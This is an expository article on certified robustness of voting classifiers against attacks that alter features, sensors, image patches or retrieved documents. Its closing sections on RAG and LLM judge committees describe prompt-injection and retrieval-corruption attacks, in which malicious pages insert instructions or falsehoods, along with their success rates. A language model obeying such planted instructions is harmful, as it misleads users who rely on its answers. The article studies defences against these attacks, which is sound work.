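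An attacker who alters f features can turn at most f correct votes into wrong ones. Counting a tie as a failure, the vote fails only if S − f ≤ m/2, which means that S is at least γm − f below its average. When f is less than γm, Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely a sum of independent votes is to fall that far short:

P(failure) ≤ exp(−2(γm − f)²/m) = exp(−2m(γ − f/m)²).

If 101 voters are each right 70% of the time, then γ = 0.2 and the bound applies as long as f is below 20.2. The binomial distribution gives the exact probability of failure. With ten altered votes, for example, the vote fails if at most 60 of the 101 voters were right to begin with.

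| Altered votes | Exact probability of failure | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.07% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 12.7% |
| 15 | 13.0% | 58.5% |
| 20 | 47.7% | 99.9% |

For ten altered votes, the bound is about eight times the true value, but it's still useful for seeing how the risk changes with m. With 1,010 voters and 100 altered votes, which is nearly the same share, the bound falls to about one in a billion.

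With perfect copies, a majority vote among 101 voters stays correct even if 50 votes are altered. If each voter is only 70% accurate, 20 altered votes are enough to make the outcome close to a coin toss.

Both columns are for an attacker who knows which sensors would have been right and alters only those. If the attacker controls a fixed set of ten sensors, about three of them would have been wrong anyway, so the probability of failure is 0.17% rather than 1.5%.

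### Voters that are barely better than a coin

Canceling the average lead takes γm altered votes, which is a fixed fraction of the voters if γ stays constant as m grows. But each voter usually becomes less accurate when more voters share the same limited information.

Suppose γ = c/√m for some constant c. Then γm = c√m, so the tolerance grows only with the square root of the number of voters. With 10,000 voters and c = 1, each voter is right 51% of the time. On average 5,100 are right, with a standard deviation of about 50, so the majority is right about 97.7% of the time. An attacker who alters 50 votes lowers this to about 84%, and one who alters 100, or 1% of the votes, lowers it to about 50%.

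The square root appears because the number of correct votes also varies by chance by an amount of order √m. When voters are this weak, the correct answer's lead is only a few times larger than that variation, and an attacker has to remove only that lead.

### Can any other classifier do better?

Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, found that in one standard model the square root limits every classifier. The class y is +1 or −1, and each feature is

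xᵢ = yμᵢ + noise,

where the noise is normally distributed. In the simplest case, the noise is independent with variance 1 and every μᵢ is 1/√n. Without an attack, the best classifier adds up the features and takes the sign of the sum, which is right 84.1% of the time for any n.

If f grows more slowly than √(n/log n), the best classifier eventually does as well as it would without an attack. If f is at least √n · log n, then in the limit no classifier does better than guessing. The threshold is therefore √n, up to logarithmic factors.

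In *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022), the same three researchers found a threshold of √n for many other kinds of noise too. The noise must have a known, smooth density that is positive everywhere, and it must meet some technical conditions. Each feature again carries a signal of c/√n.

To show that no classifier can do better, Delgosha and colleagues construct an attack that makes the two classes look identical. A positive value of xᵢ is slightly more common in class +1 than in class −1. When the class is +1 and xᵢ is positive, the attacker keeps the value with a probability equal to the ratio of the two densities, and otherwise replaces it with a random number between −1 and 1. The attacker treats negative values in class −1 in the same way. Afterwards, each feature has the same distribution in both classes. (The printed procedure swaps the probabilities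 of keeping and replacing a value, but the formulas that follow it match the version described here.)

With n = 10,000, this attack changes about 80 features on average and almost never more than 110. So an attacker who can change about 1% of the features can almost always remove all information about the class.

The guarantee for the defender is much weaker at this size. With 10,000 features, the published upper bound on the error rate is above 50% even for a single altered feature. The bound becomes informative only for much larger n, so an engineer can't use it to work out how many altered features a particular classifier will tolerate.

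### Adding up the features without the extremes

A plain sum is a linear score, so altering one unbounded feature can flip its sign. Delgosha and colleagues use a truncated score instead. Their classifier multiplies each feature by its coefficient, sorts the products, drops the f largest and the f smallest, and adds the rest. The sign of the total gives the class.

For example, let f = 1 and suppose the seven products are

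0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.2.

Their sum is 1.2, so the answer is +1. If the attacker changes the first product to −100, the sum becomes −99.3 and the answer flips. The truncated score drops −100 and 0.4, and the remaining five products add up to 0.3, so the answer is still +1.

This works because the attacker can't get an extreme value into the final sum. Let M be the largest absolute value of any product in the original input. After the attack, any product with an absolute value above M must come from an altered feature. There are at most f of these, so the classifier drops them all, and every remaining product has an absolute value of at most M. Delgosha and colleagues show that the truncated score after the attack differs from the original full sum by at most 8fM.

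In the Gaussian model with equal signals, M is roughly √(2 log n)/√n, and the full sum averages 1 or −1. The possible damage is therefore small if f is well below √(n/log n).

A majority vote is the extreme case of truncation. If n is odd and the classifier keeps only the middle product, that product has the same sign as the majority. In the Gaussian model without an attack, a vote by sign is right about 78.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the full sum. The vote is less accurate because it ignores the size of each value.

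The engineers have to choose how many values the classifier drops. *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack* sets this number equal to the attacker's budget, f, and so does *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2024). The engineers therefore have to estimate f. If their estimate is too high, the classifier discards useful information, and if it's too low, an extreme value can get through.

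Beliaev and colleagues use the same idea in neural networks. They replace the weighted sums in the first layer with truncated ones, so that extreme values don't spread through the network, and then train it on attacked examples (adversarial training). In their experiments, adversarial training alone failed, while combining it with truncation significantly reduced errors under attack on MNIST and CIFAR. Zhong and Liu later got good results from adversarial training without truncation by using a different attack in training, so truncation isn't always necessary.

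### When some features are much stronger than others

The sharp threshold at √n depends on how the information is spread. Suppose one feature has a signal of 0.8 and 9,999 others have a combined signal of 0.6. The squared signals of independent features add, so the total signal is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1 and the best accuracy without an attack is again 84.1%. But an attacker who can alter one feature can replace the strong one with noise, which limits any classifier to at most 72.6% accuracy.

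For this reason, Delgosha and colleagues' classifier first discards as many of the strongest features as the attacker could erase, then calculates the truncated score from the rest. This lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

The paper also gives an example in which accuracy falls gradually. The features come in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each with an equal share of the squared signal, and an attacker with a small budget can erase only the small blocks. If the budget f grows like n^α, with α at most 1/2, the best accuracy in the limit is Φ(√(1 − 2α)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (The paper's formula leaves out the square root.) With α = 1/4, this is 76.0%.

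Another of the paper's examples is less convincing. One feature has a signal of n^(−1/3), and the others have signals of order n^(−1/2). According to the paper, a classifier that keeps the strong feature can neutralise budgets only up to about n^(1/3), while one that drops it can go up to about n^(1/2). The lower figure reflects a weakness in the bound, and keeping the feature does no real harm, because removing one feature changes the truncated score by at most M, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

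Delgosha and colleagues prove that their classifier is optimal when the noise in different features is independent, but their upper and lower bounds don't match when the noise is correlated.

### Voters that make the same mistakes

Voters can depend on each other in two ways. They may tend to make mistakes on the same inputs, or one step by the attacker may alter the information that several of them use. These two kinds of dependence have different effects, and one can occur without the other.

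Suppose the 101 voters still have an average accuracy of 70%, but a tenth of the inputs are hard. Each voter is right on only 40% of the hard inputs and on 73.3% of the rest. The majority is now wrong on nearly all the hard inputs, so without an attack the vote fails 9.8% of the time, compared with 0.001% when all errors are independent.

Altering ten votes raises the failure rate to just over 10%. The shared mistakes make the classifier much less accurate, but they don't let the attacker alter more votes. On most of the easier inputs, the correct class still has a large lead.

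Mesterharm and colleagues' test-data bound allows for shared mistakes like these, but it assumes that altering one feature leaves the redundant ones unchanged.

### Voters that one false reading can reach

This assumption fails if several features come from the same sensor. Suppose a plant measures a flow with three sensors, and its software stores five columns: the current reading of each sensor, plus the ten-minute average and the rate of change of sensor 1's readings. Engineers train one voter on each column, and all five voters are always right on unaltered data.

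Three of the five columns come from sensor 1, so an attacker who falsifies that sensor for ten minutes wins the vote, even though the vote tolerates alterations to any two columns. To be safe, the engineers have to count f, the number of alterations, in sensors rather than columns. If they give all the columns from sensor 1 to one voter, there are only three voters, and the vote tolerates one false sensor.

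Mesterharm and colleagues avoided datasets where some features were clearly calculated from others, so their results may be too optimistic for datasets with many such features.

Statistical tests can't reliably find this kind of dependence. If two readings a and b are independent and have equal variance, then a + b and a − b are uncorrelated, but falsifying a changes both. Conversely, two separate sensors of the same make may both give wrong readings in cold weather, even though an attacker who controls one can't change the other.

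### What cloned classifiers do to a vote

Albardan, Klein and Colot (2019), in *SPOCC*, tested what happens when a vote includes copies of one classifier. They generated points in four clusters at the corners of a square, with opposite corners in the same class, and trained four small decision trees on overlapping parts of the data. Then they added more and more copies of the first tree.

In the ideal case, each of the four trees is wrong on a different cluster, so the other three outvote it there. If every vote counts equally, adding two copies of the first tree produces a three-to-three tie on the cluster it gets wrong. Adding three copies gives that tree four of the seven votes, so its answer always wins.

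Averaged over the different numbers of copies, a vote weighted by each tree's accuracy was right 76.46% of the time, compared with 82.65% for the best single tree. Weighting by accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because a copy is exactly as accurate as the original and so gets the same weight. This test used unaltered features, so it measures how much copies reduce ordinary accuracy.

The adaptive version of SPOCC scored 84.54% in the same test. It measures how strongly the classifiers' predictions depend on each other and reduces the influence of groups of closely related classifiers. For exact copies, it uses the lowest rating that any copy gives each class, so ten copies count as one.

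Counting voters that always agree as a single voter is sensible for cloned classifiers but dangerous for redundant sensors. Five sensors on the same valve also agree on every unaltered input, so they look like clones. Suppose four report "open" and an attacker makes the fifth report "closed". The four rate "closed" as almost impossible, and the fifth rates "open" as almost impossible. If the classifier takes the lowest rating for each class, the two classes tie and it picks one at random. An ordinary majority vote would correctly choose "open". Engineers should therefore merge voters that share a source of information, but keep voters that agree because they measure the same thing separately.

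### Committees that read the whole input

Many committees consist of different models that all read the same input. The usual argument for them is the Condorcet jury theorem. If the members err independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more accurate as members are added. With seven members that are each 70% accurate, for example, the majority is right 87.4% of the time.

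An attacker can reverse this effect. When every member reads every feature, one altered feature can influence all the votes, so the limit of f altered votes no longer holds. If the alteration lowers each member's accuracy to 40%, a committee of seven independent members is right only 29.0% of the time, less often than one member alone.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) tested committees of language models that judge other models' answers. Attacks that inserted text designed to change the verdict succeeded 73.8% of the time against a single model, Gemma-3-4B, but only 19.3% against a committee of seven different models.

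The jury theorem can't explain this result. If seven independent judges were each as vulnerable as Gemma-3-4B, the attacks would fool their majority about 92% of the time. Maloyan attributes the improvement to the differences between the models and notes that the theorem concerns accuracy and doesn't by itself establish robustness. Attacks on one open model also worked on another up to 62.6% of the time. The committee's success therefore depends on which attacks the other members happen to resist, whereas altering a feature can't affect a voter that never reads it.

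### A class that needs three features at once

Sometimes the features that determine the class have no copies. Mesterharm and colleagues consider one such case, in which the class is "true" when three particular features out of 1,000 all equal 1, and "false" otherwise. A voter can apply this rule only if its subset includes all three features.

A random subset of k features includes all three with probability

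k(k − 1)(k − 2) / (1000 · 999 · 998).

This exceeds one half only when k is at least 794. But if each voter uses 794 features, a single altered feature is an input to about 79% of the voters. To keep that share below half, each voter has to use fewer than 500 features, and then at most about one voter in eight has all three.

Splitting the features among voters loses the interaction between them. Suppose the correct label is "true" only when three features all equal 1, and each of three voters sees one of these features and votes "true" when it equals 1. On the input (1, 1, 0), the majority wrongly votes "true". Requiring a unanimous vote would restore the correct rule, but an attacker could then turn any "true" into "false" by altering one feature.

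No other classifier can avoid this problem, because (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0) are genuine inputs from different classes that differ in only one feature. Some inputs are safer. An attacker has to change all three features of (0, 0, 0) before the correct rule labels it "true".

### When one change always flips the class

In the conjunction, each feature still gives some information about the class. In a parity task, the class depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so a voter missing any one of the relevant features may get no information about the class.

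A hallway lamp has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. If the switches are independent and each is equally likely to be up or down, the position of one gives no information about whether the lamp is on. A voter that sees only one switch is right half the time, so γ = 0, and adding more such voters doesn't help. Flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off, so every input is one change away from the other class.

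In the SPOCC test, the class of each of the four clusters depends on whether the two coordinates have the same sign. All the trees used both coordinates, and a tree with only one could have done no better than guessing.

Redundancy can make a parity task robust, but only if the classifier uses it correctly. Suppose the task is to find the parity of two switches, each with three sensors. Flipping a switch changes three features, so a classifier can tolerate one false reading. A majority vote works if each of three voters gets one sensor from each switch. Pairing the six sensors at random often fails, because only 6 of the 15 possible pairings do this. In the other nine, one voter gets sensors from both switches, while the other two each get sensors from only one switch and can only guess the parity.

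It's better to take a majority for each switch separately and then work out whether the lamp is on. This withstands one false reading at each switch, two in total. With the three mixed pairs, two false readings in different pairs make two of the three votes wrong.

Accuracy can therefore drop sharply after splitting the features either because the input contains too little redundancy or because the voters received the wrong combinations of features. Mesterharm and colleagues suggest that practical problems contain a lot of redundancy, since small voters did well on several real datasets, but they don't consider this evidence definitive.

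### How choosing fewer features removes protection

Even when copies exist, a learning algorithm may discard them. Many algorithms try to use as few features as possible because this makes a model easier to run and interpret. For the valve, one sensor is enough for perfect accuracy on unaltered inputs, so such an algorithm may drop the other four. Accuracy on unaltered inputs stays at 100%, but the classifier then tolerates no false readings, down from two. Mesterharm and colleagues warn that such algorithms may be more vulnerable because they can learn rules that remove redundancy.

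The loss of robustness is just as easy to miss when the voters are noisy. If the engineers keep only 31 of 101 independent voters, each 70% accurate, the majority is still right 99.0% of the time on unaltered inputs. But when an attacker alters six votes, the smaller group fails about 46% of the time, compared with 0.14% for all 101.

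## How does voting work when whole patches, sensors or documents are altered?

An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign, takes over a flow sensor or edits a web page changes many features at once. Voting still gives a guarantee if we count how many votes such a block of features can affect. If a block can affect at most c votes, altering it can't change the prediction as long as the winning class leads every other class by more than 2c votes. Designers can keep c small by assigning features to voters with these blocks in mind.

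### Counting the columns that a sticker touches

Levine and Feizi adapted their random-subset method to stickers in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020). In their most successful version, the network receives only one vertical band of the image, s pixels wide. An image w pixels wide has w such bands, counting those that wrap around from the right edge to the left, and the network casts one vote per band. With so few votes, the classifier can count them all, so the certificate holds with certainty.

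Suppose a patch is p pixels wide and starts at column a, and each band is s pixels wide. A band touches the patch if it starts anywhere from column a − s + 1 to column a + p − 1, so the patch touches p + s − 1 bands. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, a 5-by-5 patch with s = 4 touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 32 bands. To guarantee that the patch can't change the result, the winner needs a lead of more than 16 votes, such as 25 to 7.

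Each of these bands contains 128 pixels. If every voter used 128 scattered pixels instead, 25 altered pixels would reach about 97% of the voters. To keep that share at a quarter, each voter could use only 11 scattered pixels. Knowing the shape of the attack therefore lets each voter use more than ten times as many pixels. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that voters using scattered pixels work better than voters using compact patches, but they compared groups with the same number of pixels.

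Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks. A 12-by-12 block has 144 pixels, and a 5-by-5 patch overlaps blocks at (5 + 12 − 1)² = 256 of the 1,024 positions, again a quarter. Bands gave better certificates in the experiments, although by this count blocks should do about as well. A band runs the full height of the image, so it may be more likely to include part of the main object.

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) keeps the same vote but switches the network to a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small squares and can skip the hidden ones. It therefore works better when most of the image is missing. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, with bands 19 pixels wide, a 32-by-32 patch overlaps at most 50 of the 224 bands.

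### When the patch has an unexpected shape

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared general defences with patch defences on CIFAR-10. They considered all eight rectangles of 24 pixels, from 1 by 24 to 24 by 1, as well as a 5-by-5 square. BagCert is a patch defence designed to depend less on the patch's shape, and interval bound propagation tracks the range of values that each part of a network can take under attack. The table gives certified accuracy:

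| Defence | 24 pixels, worst rectangle | 24 pixels, best rectangle | 5-by-5 square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint groups, 180 voters with run-off | 41.6% | 41.6% | 41.0% |
| Random subsets, improved analysis | 37.3% | 37.3% | 36.4% |
| Levine and Feizi's patch defence | 0.0% | 72.7% | 57.7% |
| BagCert | 43.1% | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| Interval bound propagation | not reported | not reported | 30.3% |

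The result is 0% because a patch 24 pixels wide and one pixel high touches at least 24 of the 32 bands, however narrow they are, so even a unanimous vote can't give a certificate. The same patch turned upright touches only s bands.

The 41.6% for disjoint groups holds for any 24 pixels, even if they are scattered across the image or split between several stickers. Two stickers could reach twice as many bands as one, so the patch defences' certificates shrink or disappear. A patch defence certifies many more images if the engineers are confident that an attacker will use one compact sticker. Without that confidence, they have less reason to choose one, because BagCert's worst case is only 1.5 percentage points better than that of a defence that makes no assumption about shape.

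### Covering the sticker instead of outvoting it

The leading patch defences have since moved from voting to masking. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that masking outperforms voting when the classifier gives a single answer. *CertMask* treats a masking method, PatchCleanser, as the state of the art. It uses square patches covering up to 3% of an ImageNet photograph and 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, the area of the 5-by-5 square above.

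PatchCleanser has the network classify an image several times, each time with a different part masked. On a 32-by-32 image, 36 masks of 9 by 9 pixels are enough to ensure that at least one completely covers any 5-by-5 patch. If all the answers agree, the program outputs that answer. If not, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds a second mask in every position. If a minority answer stays the same under every second mask, the program outputs it. Otherwise, it outputs the majority answer.

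An image has a certificate if the network classifies the unaltered version correctly under every pair of masks. This is enough because, when the first mask covers the patch, the attacked image looks the same as the unaltered one, and the network is right whatever second mask the program adds. If that mask's answer is in the minority, it therefore survives. A wrong minority answer is always rejected, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct answer.

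Voting requires most of the bands to give the right answer, while this proof requires only one mask to cover the patch, so the network can be given much more of the image. Two masks hide at most 162 of the 1,024 pixels, whereas keeping only a four-pixel-wide band hides 896.

But a masking certificate is hard to use on a new image, because the image may already have a sticker on it. If it does, pairs of masks that leave the sticker visible will often produce the attacker's answer, and the check fails. *MRCert* addresses this problem, and says that earlier defences either can't certify an image that already has a sticker or can, but are less accurate on unaltered images. Band voting can certify an image with a sticker on it, because certificates based on vote counts also work on altered inputs.

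### How many sensors must react?

The five valve sensors all measure the same thing, but in most plants different sensors measure different quantities, and the controller combines their readings to work out the plant's state, such as a tank's level and inflow. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) determines how many sensors with false readings a controller can tolerate if the plant follows known linear equations and genuine readings contain no noise.

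The condition requires any two different states to produce different readings on more than 2f sensors at some point during the observation period. In other words, if any 2f sensors are removed, the rest must still determine the state. This matches the earlier rule that unaltered inputs from different classes must differ in more than 2f features, and the proof is similar.

For example, suppose a tank's level rises each minute by the inflow, and the controller has two minutes of readings from three level sensors and two flow meters. Two states with the same level but different inflows give different readings on all five sensors, immediately on the flow meters and a minute later on the level sensors. Two states with the same inflow but different levels give different readings only on the three level sensors. Tolerating f false sensors requires any two states to differ on more than 2f sensors,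 so this plant tolerates one false sensor, while five level sensors would tolerate two.

With five level sensors and no flow meters, the plant would tolerate two altered sensors. The level and inflow can be calculated from any one sensor, using its first reading for the level and the difference between its two readings for the inflow. Each sensor's readings therefore determine the whole state, so the condition for tolerating f altered sensors out of n is the usual n ≥ 2f + 1.

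No linear plant can tolerate false readings from half or more of its sensors. Fawzi and colleagues prove that a linear system with randomly chosen coefficients can, with probability 1, tolerate false readings from any number of sensors below half. Real plants may tolerate fewer, because their coefficients aren't random. In the example, the flow meters don't react to the level, so the coefficient linking them is exactly zero.

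Engineers can sometimes raise the limit by changing how the plant operates. If a local controller adjusts the inflow according to the level, the flow meters also carry information about the level. All five sensors then react to every difference between states, and the plant tolerates two false sensors. Fawzi and colleagues prove that suitable feedback achieves the maximum for any plant that engineers can fully control through a single input, while leaving them almost free to choose how quickly the plant responds. The local controller must receive genuine readings, for instance by cable, and the attacker must be able to reach only the link to a remote monitoring centre.

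Recovering the state can take a lot of computation even when the condition holds. The best possible method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the readings, which is NP-hard in general. A faster method chooses the state with the smallest total discrepancy, but it may tolerate fewer false sensors. Suppose three sensors measure a quantity whose true value is 0, and one of them multiplies it by ten. If an attacker makes that sensor report 10 while the others report 0, the total discrepancy is 10 for the value 0 but only 2 for the value 1. The faster method therefore chooses 1, even though 0 matches the readings of two of the three sensors.

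Fawzi and colleagues assume the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) proves that, with suitable feedback, the maximum stays the same even if the attacked sensors change at every time step.

### One answer from each document

Many search engines and chatbots answer a question by retrieving documents and passing them to a language model, a program that generates text. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. If the model reads all the documents together, one malicious page can control the answer by stating a falsehood or including instructions to the model. Here each document is a feature that the attacker can rewrite completely.

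*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG. By default, the model answers from each of n = 10 documents separately, and the system then combines the answers, using a majority vote for multiple-choice questions. An attacker who gets f pages into the top ten pushes out the lowest-ranked f documents and leaves the other n − f unchanged. If the leading answer among those n − f is more than f votes ahead, the attacker can't change the result. The lead doesn't have to exceed 2f because this count already excludes the displaced documents' votes.

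Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest". RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and has the model write a final answer from only the common ones. Suppose a keyword must appear in two answers and the attacker controls one document. If "Everest" appears in six genuine answers, it is always kept. If "Fuji" appears in none, it is dropped, because the attacker can add it to only one answer. But the attacker can decide whether a keyword that appears in one genuine answer is kept. To certify the final answer, Xiang and colleagues generate it for every combination of these borderline keywords and check that it is always right. If there are too many combinations, they count the question as uncertified.

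A second version combines the answers while the model is writing them. At each step, it adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word (strictly, word fragment) when using each document separately. A malicious document can add at most 1 to any word's total, so f malicious documents can't overturn a lead of more than f.

Xiang and colleagues tested these methods on news questions from RealtimeQA and search queries from Natural Questions, using 100 questions from each and the top ten Google results. With the language model Llama-2-7B, they obtained these results for majority voting on multiple-choice questions and keyword counting on the others:

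| Questions | All documents read together, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified for one malicious document |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57% | 56% | 31% |

Each test used only 100 questions, so the certified figures for short answers have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, but the drop from 69% to 34% on RealtimeQA is much larger than that. Part of the drop comes from the harder format, since accuracy without an attack also fell, but much of it probably comes from how hard it is to prove anything about free text. Under an actual attack that inserted instructions into one document, accuracy on the short RealtimeQA questions was 64% with keyword counting and 1% when the model read all the documents together.

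Generating separate answers made the system 1.16 to 3.65 times slower. Another model rated the quality of biographies produced with keyword counting at 62.2 out of 100, compared with 71.8 for biographies the system wrote after reading all the documents together.

### Choosing documents that agree

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to select documents. A second model checks each pair of answers for contradictions, and the program finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. It breaks ties in favor of documents that the search engine ranked higher. The language model then reads the selected documents together, which preserves more information than a list of keywords.

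If the contradiction check never errs, this works whenever f < n/2. The n − f genuine documents agree with one another, and a set containing a malicious document can't include any genuine one, so it has at most f members. With an imperfect check, Shen and colleagues prove that the probability of selecting a malicious document shrinks exponentially as n grows, if f is at most n/5 and the error rates are low enough. For ten documents, two of them malicious, the check must wrongly find a contradiction in fewer than 1 in 16 pairs of genuine answers. Counting errors of all kinds, the checking model they used gets about 9% of ordinary test pairs and 30% of deliberately difficult ones wrong, so it may not meet these conditions.

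In tests with GPT-4o-mini and one malicious document among ten, the method did slightly better than RobustRAG on short questions and much better on biographies. When the malicious document was ranked first, the method scored 70% on RealtimeQA and 77.9 on biographies, compared with 68% and 60.4 for RobustRAG. These results apply to particular attacks and come with no certificate for any question.

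For larger collections, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random pairs of documents from a set of 50, favouring highly ranked documents. The top document appears in about 19% of pairs and the last in about 0.1%, so the ranking acts like the weights in a weighted Hamming metric. This helps only if high positions are harder for the attacker to reach. With the model Mistral-7B, accuracy on RealtimeQA was 72% both without an attack and with a malicious document in last place, but 54% when the malicious document came first.

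*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every subset of k documents, or a sample when there are too many. It represents each subset as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, finds the smallest ball containing more than half the points, and uses the subset at its centre. If f of the n documents are malicious, the clean subsets must be a majority, so C(n−f, k) must exceed half of C(n, k). The same condition applies to a vote over all subsets of features. With ten documents in pairs, it holds for two malicious documents (28 of 45 pairs are clean) but not for three (21 of 45).

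*PRA-RAG* proves a limit on how far the combined representation can move, but doesn't prove that the answer stays correct. The practical limit is an angle equal to three times a calculated radius. Two directions can't be more than 180° apart, so the limit rules out nothing once the radius reaches 60°. Tan and colleagues report 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate on MSMARCO, a collection of search questions, when 20% of the documents are malicious.

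### Do enough documents contain the answer?

Several of these guarantees assume that most of the retrieved documents are honest. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which removes documents that are unusual according to a separate language model, states this assumption and leaves higher shares of malicious documents to future work. But an honest document may not answer the question. Suppose seven of ten documents are honest, but only two of those seven contain the answer. If the other five abstain, the three malicious documents win by three votes to two.

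Useful documents must therefore outnumber malicious ones, as Xiang and colleagues state. They acknowledge that the number of useful documents varies from question to question, and that for some questions no method can succeed. In their tests, retrieving more documents helped, but the gains became smaller beyond ten because lower-ranked documents added less relevant information.

Shen and colleagues faced the same problem. They told the model to reply "I don't know" when a document was irrelevant, and did not count those replies. They also prepared a version of Natural Questions in which every document was relevant, for a test with up to 40% malicious documents. Their method performed well in that test, but it would get fewer useful votes from ordinary search results.

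Documents can also share a source. If four of the ten pages copy the same press release, an attacker who falsifies the release before they copy it can affect four votes. f then has to count sources, as it does when several columns are calculated from one sensor, but a list of search results doesn't show which pages copied from which.

Some questions can't be fully answered from any single document. To find out where a film's director was born, the model may need one page that names the director and another that gives the birthplace. A voter that sees only one of these pages can't answer, however many unaltered pages there are. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into parts and voting on each part separately, but they haven't tested this.
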